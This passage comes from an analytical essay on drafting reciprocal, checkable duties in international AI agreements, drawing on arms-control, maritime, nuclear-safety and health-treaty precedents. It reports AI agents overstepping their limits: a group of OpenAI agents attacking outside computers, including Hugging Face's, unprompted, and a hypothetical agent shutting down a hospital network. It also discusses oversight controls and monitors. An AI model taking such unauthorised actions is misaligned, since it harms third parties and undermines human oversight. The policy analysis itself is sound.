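A reciprocal condition is most useful in the third case. In the first it is unnecessary, and in the second and fourth at least one state would rather race even if the other paused. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether the race can be won. They cite open letters from experts and opinion polls to argue that perceptions of the danger are rising. This evidence is limited because the model depends on what governments believe, and a government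 may rate the danger lower than its voters do.

### Experiments with conditional promises

Laboratory experiments test whether people who would like to cooperate hold back for fear of being exploited. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Every token contributed to a common pot returned 0.4 of a token to each of the four members, so the group gained from each contribution while the contributor lost. Participants filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, and roughly a third gave nothing whatever the others did.

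In an ordinary public good experiment, people have to guess what the others will give. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) tests a mechanism that removes this guesswork. Each participant could send an offer of the form "I will contribute if at least this many of us contribute in total", and the mechanism then carried out the offers that were consistent with each other. Over repeated rounds, contributions were higher with these conditional offers than with ordinary voluntary giving. A later version, developed with Sofianos, lets people offer an amount on condition that the total reaches a level they name. Both versions let a participant choose an offer that can never leave them worse off than if nobody had contributed.

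The thresholds that states choose can determine whether any of them exercises restraint. Suppose that, of five states, two will restrain themselves if at least three states do in total, one if at least four do, and one only if all five do. The fifth refuses outright. No group of states meets all its members' conditions, so no state restrains itself. If the state that wanted four accepts three, it and the first two restrain themselves. The state that insisted on all five then benefits without contributing. If it lowers its threshold to four, it joins them.

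These experiments support the idea that some people fail to cooperate because they fear exploitation, and that a conditional offer can remove that fear. They provide much less evidence about whether states would keep their promises. In the laboratory, the mechanism collects every contribution it announces, so nobody can promise to contribute and then secretly withhold. A treaty needs verification to guard against this, and its Parties have far more at stake than the participants in an experiment.

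### Two treaties with conditions on outsiders

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 set a strict limit that would loosen if others stayed out. Britain, the United States and France agreed that new battleships would carry guns of no more than 14 inches. Because they worried about Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations that January, they also agreed that the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose.

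The trigger worked because the text named the states concerned and set a date, and everyone could see whether a government had agreed. The text also specified the fallback, so the Parties moved to a looser limit instead of losing the limit altogether. However, the clause did not protect them equally while they waited. The United States had designed its next battleships to take either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and switched to the larger size. Britain had to order guns earlier to finish its ships in time, so its new King George V class kept the 14-inch ones. The looser limit was also below what Japan was building. In November 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, with guns of about 18 inches.

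The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list includes those most able to build a bomb. This means no government is bound by the full treaty while a capable rival has not ratified it.

The drawback is that each of the 44 states has a veto. India objected to the rule during the negotiations and never signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. That left nine of the 44 ratifications missing. States that have ratified may hold conferences to encourage the rest, but they cannot waive the requirement. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only three named states and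 40 others, and entered into force within two years of opening for signature.

Nuclear testing nearly stopped even though the condition was not met. North Korea was the only state to announce a test between 1999 and 2025. The treaty may be only part of the reason, since several nuclear powers had already stopped testing and could maintain their weapons without explosions.

Drafters of an AI agreement would probably have to name both the United States and China, because omitting either would exclude many of the leading developers. Naming more states adds reassurance, but it also gives each of them a possible veto. A clause modelled on the London treaty would avoid the veto by applying a strict duty from the start and stating what happens if a named state has not joined by a set date.

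### What companies promise if their rivals do not

AI companies face the same problem, and some have written it into their safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if responsible developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

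*Time* reported that the February text promised to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the main change is that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

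OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

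Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 contains a broader reservation, that Google's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. It describes these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them.

The OpenAI exception is the closest of the three to a usable treaty clause, since it specifies an event, requires public notice and sets a minimum. Google's reservation does not specify how many others must act, or by when. Anthropic's February condition depends on its leaders' view of who is ahead, so two companies that each believe they are second could both carry on. But OpenAI's minimum depends on its rival's standard. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 80 attacks in 100. OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 99 to 81 and remain ahead. If the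 rival then relaxed its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own again. Only the requirement not to raise the overall risk would stop this decline, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. A treaty could add a fixed minimum and let an outside body confirm the rival's conduct.

### Slowing down, but only so far

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of automated AI research.

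Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned this into a plan in September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are safe, without halting training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

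The plan's three steps depend to different degrees on what others do. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which needs government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for such an agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on AI's improvement of itself, for which Amodei cites the US-Soviet limits on missiles as a model. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like any other from outside, so cheating could stay hidden for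 a long time.

Amodei also argues for a limit on how much democracies should slow down on their own. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that pacing is "limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian states. If they slowed by more than that lead, he argues, Chinese projects would overtake them, take the risks the Americans had avoided and perhaps gain military dominance. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He would do this partly by withholding advanced chips and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

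This limit makes the first moves easier, since democracies can begin without waiting for China. But their total slowdown cannot be longer than their lead. If the lead were eight months, the rest of Amodei's extra year or two would have to come from widening it or from Chinese restraint, and widening it makes Chinese restraint harder to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

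In his November essay, Amodei focused on American law. He still regarded stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He continued to support talks with China alongside export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to those who fear losing to China as being that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. A domestic law based on this reasoning would not need to depend on China doing the same until that advantage ran out.

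President Trump rejected the call to slow down. He argued that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). According to The New Indian Express, he also called fears about AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If winning matters that much, a Chinese promise of restraint is of little use to the United States unless it can detect a breach almost immediately.

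NIPP (2026) makes a more detailed case against negotiated limits, arguing that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. NIPP also considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology whose development depends on chips, factories and skilled people. These objections are strong against a treaty that limits the number of advanced models, but weaker against a duty to withhold a model with one specified dangerous ability, because that duty would leave most of the competition unaffected.

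NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, though Trump has been more willing to sell it chips. Their disagreement over pace has not ruled out smaller steps. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has since endorsed measures similar to embedded evaluators and set up an incident hotline with China.

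Reciprocal duties have the best prospects where racing alone brings little advantage. Shultz notes that Amodei thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, the lowest of his four levels. Neither government gains much by letting its companies' models help terrorists start an epidemic. In the repeated game, this is like cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3, so that a state would restrain itself even if cheating were never discovered. A limit on AI research itself is much harder to agree on, because both governments think that research could decide the race.

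## Writing duties without numbers that can still be checked

A state can make its restraint depend on other states' restraint only if it can tell whether they are keeping their promises. The rules against oil pollution from ships show that a numerical limit may not be enough to make a promise checkable, and that a rule about something visible can work better.

### Two rules for oil tankers

A tanker that has delivered its oil takes on seawater as ballast to keep it stable on the way back. Crews traditionally pumped this water into the empty cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, and then pumped the mixture into the sea before loading again. Governments addressed the problem in two ways under MARPOL, a 1970s convention on pollution from ships.

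The first was to limit discharges. A teaching page by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell at the University of Oregon explains that a captain must keep any discharge within three separate limits. As originally agreed, these allowed a new tanker to release at most 1/30,000 of its cargo, at no more than 60 litres per nautical mile, and only when more than 50 nautical miles from land. A new tanker carrying 200,000 tonnes could therefore release just under 7 tonnes of oil. The second was to require owners of large new crude oil tankers to install separate ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

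Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared compliance with the discharge limits and the equipment requirement. Operators often broke the discharge limits, while almost all owners installed the required equipment. Shipping companies had a strong financial reason to break both rules, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

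The required equipment was much easier to check than discharges were. A crew could discharge oil at night, far from any inspector, and a pilot who spotted a slick could seldom measure it or prove which ship had left it. But inspectors could check for ballast tanks when the ship reached port. Equipment violations were also easier to punish. A port could detain a ship that lacked the equipment, which cost the owner money every day, whereas punishment for a discharge at sea usually depended on whether the country where the ship was registered prosecuted the case.

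Few owners were able to break the equipment rule. An owner needed a shipyard to build the tanker, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it and an insurer to cover it, and any of them could refuse. In a companion paper, Mitchell (1994) concludes that the system forced owners to comply "by preventing most violations".

This comparison covers only two rules in one industry, so it does not prove that duties without numbers work better than duties with them. The equipment rule itself contained a number, since it applied only to tankers above a certain size. Its advantage was that inspectors could see the equipment before any oil reached the water. Some equipment also prevents pollution more reliably than other equipment. A crew can leave a washing system switched off, but separate ballast tanks keep most of the seawater away from the oil whatever the crew does.

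### Results, steps and reasonable care

The discharge limits imposed a duty to achieve a result, and the equipment rule imposed a duty to take a step. Many treaties also contain duties to take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence. The table gives an invented AI example of each.

| Duty | Example | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve a result | No AI agent run from a Party's territory breaks into an outside computer system | A break-in |
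| Take a step | Developers keep a log of every action their agents take | A missing or incomplete log |
| Take reasonable care | A Party takes all reasonable measures to prevent break-ins | A judgement that a careful government would have done more |

A duty to achieve a result requires what governments ultimately want, but they may discover a breach only after the harm, or never. If the duty is to take a specific step, inspectors can check it before any harm occurs, although a Party may take the step and still suffer a break-in. A duty of care covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but governments can disagree about what is reasonable.

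The verb in a treaty does not always settle whether a Party has promised a result or only its best efforts. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on a state's duty to "ensure" that the seabed mining companies it sponsors obey the rules. They said that the state must do its utmost, but that a company's breach does not by itself put the state in breach. They added that the care a state owes can increase with the risk and with new scientific knowledge.

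A duty of care is valuable in an AI agreement because it can become stricter as models become more capable, without anyone amending the text. But someone has to decide how strict it has become, and the agreement may have no court to do so.

### Improve the plant or close it

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) sets no limit on the chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant. Its Article 6 instead gives each government a sequence of duties for the plants it already has:

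1. It must have the plant's safety reviewed "as soon as possible".
2. Where necessary, it must ensure that the operator urgently makes "all reasonably practicable improvements".
3. If the plant cannot be upgraded, plans "should be implemented" to shut it down as soon as practically possible.

Other governments can easily establish whether the review happened. The duty to make improvements is harder to check because it sets a standard of care, requiring only those that are "reasonably practicable." In British safety law, this phrase means that an employer must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The convention does not define it. However, Article 5 requires each government to report on how it has carried out every obligation, and the other Parties examine the reports in a peer review. Although the phrase does not settle which improvements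 are required, reviewers can ask which ones a government rejected as impracticable, and why.

The shutdown clause is much weaker. Its verb is "should", while the duties to review and improve use "shall". Its trigger is also badly drafted, because read literally it applies only if a government cannot make the improvements that are reasonably practicable, and an improvement that nobody can make was never practicable. The drafters presumably meant a plant that remains too dangerous after all practicable improvements, but the article does not define how dangerous that is. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* also lets a government consider its whole energy situation and the available alternatives when it chooses the closing date, which gives a country that depends on one old reactor for much of its electricity the strongest case for delay.

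Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed old Soviet-designed reactors in the 2000s as a condition of joining the European Union. Lithuania's accession terms required it to close one of the two units at its Ignalina plant before 2005 and the other by the end of 2009. The terms contained no measure of safety, but they were easy to check because they named the plant and the dates. Lithuania kept them because it wanted to join.

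According to a treaty document of the US Congress, the convention aimed for every Party to reach a higher level of safety over time through self-improvement and periodic review. The United States needed no new legislation to comply. A duty to make practicable improvements suits countries that already have strong regulators, since it requires the most from those with the worst plants. Ratification alone is therefore poor evidence that a government has changed anything.

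### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The main existing treaty on AI has the same problem. The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and was not written to prevent catastrophes. It sets no numerical limits, and its duties vary widely in strength.

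| Wording | Subject | What a Party must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| "shall establish or designate" | An independent body to oversee compliance | The body, with its powers and staff |
| "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Accountability for harm caused by AI | Laws or other measures aimed at this |
| "shall seek to ensure" | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | An attempt |
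| "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Reliability of AI systems | Whatever it considers appropriate |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Supervised environments for testing AI | Nothing |

The duty to have an oversight body is the easiest to check, because another government can ask for the body's name, budget and legal powers. Duties to "adopt or maintain" are looser. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a Party can meet them with laws it had before the convention. A government can therefore join without changing anything if its existing laws are good enough, but the convention gives no test for deciding whether they are.

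Article 16 comes closest to a safety rule. It requires Parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Parties must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on any use of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty is conditional, but each Party decides for itself whether the condition is met, as the Council of Europe confirms, and a Party that decides it is met only has to consider a moratorium or ban.

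The convention's exceptions remove much of what matters for AI safety. The convention does not cover national defence, and no Party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that uses a powerful model only to build the next one could argue that it has not made the model available. People who fear losing control of AI research are worried about this kind of use.

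Parties must apply the convention to public authorities, but for private companies they may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. Each government must at least declare its choice, a simple and observable step. Norway chose the full principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its existing AI Act.

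A Party's first report is due within two years of joining, and later ones are due "periodically", with no set interval. A Conference of the Parties may recommend how to interpret the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. The conference also has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when the Council's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties requests it. If most Parties do not want to discuss a weak clause, they can choose not to request a meeting.

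None of these duties was binding in December 2026. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states that had also signed by late October, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but none had ratified. Since the convention takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, it cannot enter into force before February 2027. China took no part in the negotiations and can join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

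### How a compute threshold decays

A compute threshold is easier to check than a word like "appropriate". If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of this capacity, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips 90 days. The developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a duty applies. Inspectors can compare the developer's answer with records of chip purchases and electricity use.

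Larger training runs are harder to hide. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. Parties may argue about which stages of training to count, but once they have settled that, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is clearly above a threshold of 10²⁶.

Unfortunately, the number soon stops corresponding to the danger. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. If a given ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it takes

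10²⁶ ÷ 6^t.

The table applies this formula, using the same chips throughout.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

At this rate the requirement halves about every four and a half months. A project that once needed a large data centre would need only about 150 chips three years later, and newer chips would reduce that further. By then, a treaty that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would exempt models as capable as those it was written to control, because they could be trained with less than a two-hundredth of that amount.

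The decline may be slower for small projects. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. The sixfold figure is therefore a better guide to the first year or two than to what a university could do with a few dozen chips.

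Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the leading developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the best-known threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. He added that relying on this threshold alone had meant that regulation did not cover the attack on Hugging Face's computers.

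Anthropic called a compute threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of that progress. Any treaty that relies on a compute threshold therefore needs a quick way to update it.

The disclosure also showed that training compute is harder to observe than people who favour it as a measure suggest. Anthropic, like its competitors, had kept its figures secret, and outsiders had generally overestimated them. Counting the chips in a data centre shows how much compute a developer could use for training, but finding out how much it used for one model requires access to its records.

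Its implications for treaties are disputed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, since dangerous projects might soon fit into clusters nobody monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said only "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. If the most dangerous abilities still require very large training runs, a threshold could catch them for some time. Both points can be right, because a threshold may work for the first model with a dangerous ability but fail for the many that match it a year or two later.

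A training threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses once it is running. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one simulated cyber attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Two governments could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one allowed it fewer tokens.

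Other precise measures can also fail to reflect progress. OpenAI proposed basing limits on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. IT之家 reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss, although their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Drafters can reduce the problem by pairing a number with a description. A duty might cover every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and any other model that a developer uses for AI research. The description would still apply after the number became obsolete.

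### Rewriting "ensure human oversight"

A future AI treaty could easily contain the sentence "Parties shall ensure human oversight of advanced AI systems." A government might claim to comply because its developers employ safety staff, and other Parties would struggle to prove it wrong. The Council of Europe gives a more useful description in its commentary on decisions that affect people's rights. Where appropriate, an AI system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator, and the people who oversee it should have the competence, training and authority to do so. Drafters could turn these qualities into three steps:

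> Before a developer lets AI agents carry out AI research, the Party in whose territory it operates shall require it to:
>
> 1. install a control that stops every agent and that no agent can alter, and demonstrate it to government inspectors;
> 2. keep a named, trained person on duty whenever agents are running, with authority to use the control without asking anyone;
> 3. record every action the agents take in a log they cannot edit, and let inspectors read any part of it.

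An inspector can arrive unannounced, find the person on duty and ask for a demonstration on a group of agents. She can then pick an hour at random and compare the log with the company's network records. If the agents contacted an outside computer and the log does not show it, the developer has failed the third step. The clause contains no numbers, but words such as "before", "every" and "named" are precise enough to leave little room for dispute.

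Anthropic already tracks how much of its agents' activity its monitoring covers, how quickly the monitoring responds and how often it escalates a case, according to Infobae. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these. A treaty could also adopt Kaplan's proposal that developers wait for a period before they deploy a frontier model internally to help build its successor. Inspectors would need only two dates to check compliance.

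But the rewriting loses some of the original meaning, because a developer could take all three steps without anyone understanding what its agents are doing. Anthropic's study covered more than 30,000 agents running at once, and its monitors blocked roughly 21,000 of the agents' billion or more decisions. At five minutes each, one person could review the blocked decisions in about a working year, but nobody could read the other billion, so human overseers depend on automated monitors to choose what they see. The stop control resembles the tankers' washing system more than their ballast tanks, since it prevents harm only if someone notices a problem and uses it.

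The three steps also cover fewer agents than the original sentence. They apply to agents that carry out AI research, but not to one that runs a power station or advises a general. The steps may become outdated if developers start to organise their agents differently. After an accident, a government that had enforced all three could argue that it had done everything it promised.

Drafters can avoid part of this loss by keeping the general duty and listing the specific steps as a minimum: "Parties shall ensure human oversight, including at least the following." An inspector could then establish within a day that a log was missing or an operator absent. The Parties would still have to argue among themselves about whether oversight was adequate in other respects, which is a matter of judgement.

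## When wording is too vague to trigger action

Governments that argue about whether oversight is adequate still agree that they have a duty to oversee. With vaguer wording, they may disagree about whether they have a duty at all. Suppose twenty states adopt the sentence "If AI poses a serious risk, Parties take appropriate measures." An AI agent run by a company in one of them then breaks into a foreign hospital's network and shuts it down for a day.

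The hospital's government calls the risk serious and expects action. The company's government replies that the agent exploited an ordinary software flaw, that the hospital has since fixed it and that nobody died. The sentence doesn't specify how bad an event must be to trigger the duty or who decides, so each government judges for itself. Even if the company's government agreed that the risk was serious, it could send the company a warning letter and call that an appropriate measure, and the other Parties would have no agreed evidence of a breach.

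Naming a decision-maker solves much of this problem, as it did when European courts interpreted vague competition rules, but the voting rule matters. If all twenty governments have to agree, and each would independently recognise a real emergency 95% of the time, they would all agree only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In practice, the government whose own company is at fault is the most likely to refuse to agree.

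### Negotiating disarmament "in good faith"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons and bars the other parties from acquiring them. In return, Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The states without nuclear weapons accepted much firmer terms. Under Article III, they had to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. The original members had to start negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring them into force within 18 months of starting talks. Article VI sets no deadlines. Several non-aligned countries had wanted it to list specific steps, such as a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union would not accept a list.

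The two groups have read the article differently ever since.

| Question | Usual reading of the nuclear-armed Parties | Usual reading of the other Parties |
|---|---|---|
| What does a Party owe? | A sincere attempt to negotiate | Negotiations that end in disarmament |
| By when? | When security conditions allow | "An early date", which passed long ago |
| What counts as evidence? | Cuts in stockpiles since the Cold War | New weapons programmes and the lack of disarmament talks |

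Each side has facts to support it. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023, and Christopher Ford, then an American official responsible for non-proliferation, argued in 2007 that Article VI requires a Party only to try in good faith to reach an agreement. But all five recognised nuclear states are modernising their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

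The International Court of Justice came close to settling what Article VI requires in an advisory opinion of July 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked only whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, but the court went further. The judges held unanimously that states must pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They described this as a duty to achieve a precise result by a particular course of conduct, which is close to the reading of the non-nuclear states.

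The opinion changed little, because it was advisory, set no date and gave no test for telling a sincere negotiator from one who is stalling. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sought a binding judgment by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without ruling on the merits, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. An American appeals court also refused to rule in 2017, holding that the question belonged to the political branches.

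More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, no court has ruled on whether any state has broken Article VI, and governments still argue about it at the treaty's review conferences. In November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting, which produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear governments could disagree about whether that agreement counts as pursuing negotiations or only as talking about holding them, and neither side could prove its case from the wording of Article VI.

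The article may still have helped keep disarmament on the agenda, but the large negotiated cuts came through separate treaties between Washington and Moscow, which specified weapon types, numbers, dates and inspections.

### A health alarm with loose criteria

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, avoid two of Article VI's problems. They contain a trigger and name the person who decides whether an event has met it.

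The process begins with the country where a disease appears. It has 48 hours to assess the event against four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Countries must always notify the WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox. Words such as "serious" and "significant" leave room for argument, but the regulations at least specify who answers the questions, how many positive answers are enough and when the notification is due.

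The trigger for a WHO emergency declaration is looser. Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general may declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The regulations do not define "extraordinary".

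Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020) read 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks, including influenza, Ebola, Zika and Covid-19, to see how consistently the committees had applied these three criteria. For each statement, they recorded which criteria the committee cited and how it explained its advice. They found that the committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. They recommended standard guidelines for interpreting the criteria and a clear justification for each decision.

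The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 illustrates the problem. By June 2019 it had reached Uganda. The committee accepted that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but advised against declaring an emergency, partly because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Whether a declaration would help is a reasonable question, but a different one from whether the outbreak potentially requires international coordination. The director-general declared an emergency the following month, after a case appeared in the city of Goma.

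Mullen and colleagues' findings show that a government could not reliably predict from the criteria when the alarm would be raised, even though allowing such predictions is much of the purpose of a trigger. The findings don't show that the decisions were wrong, because the study covered the reasons that committees published, which may leave out some of what members discussed in private.

Covid-19 also showed that declaring an emergency may not lead to action if governments aren't obliged to respond. The WHO director-general declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after the emergency committee had divided over whether to recommend one. The declaration allowed him to issue recommendations, but governments did not have to follow them, and many did little for weeks. An independent panel that reviewed the response later called February 2020 a lost month.

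In 2024 governments amended the regulations to add a higher alarm level, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can use it for an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four more conditions. The disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid and enhanced international action by whole governments and societies. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

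A second level is useful because an official can now raise an alarm without raising the highest one. The conditions for the higher level are also more concrete than "extraordinary", since doctors can count hospital beds. But the amendments left the lower level's loose criteria in place, and the director-general has to apply those first. People will also disagree about what counts as "high risk" or "substantial". The higher alarm mostly calls for more cooperation on supplies and finance, so each government can still decide how much to do.

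An AI agreement could copy the notification system with little change, but it should make the declaration trigger a duty to respond.

### Known and unknown danger points

Better drafting cannot always supply a clear trigger, because sometimes nobody knows where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation in a 2012 experiment modelled on climate negotiations, with 400 students playing in groups of ten.

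Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost every player €15. Players first exchanged nonbinding proposals for a group total and nonbinding pledges of what they would buy, and then bought chips in private.

Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips to avoid the catastrophe, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and players proposed ambitious totals but contributed much less.

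The payoffs explain the difference. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the next chip saves its buyer €15 and costs at most €1. Once the players expect one another to do their part, nobody gains by holding back. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also returns €0.05, so a player who pays €1 gets back €0.20. The whole group gains €2 from it, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

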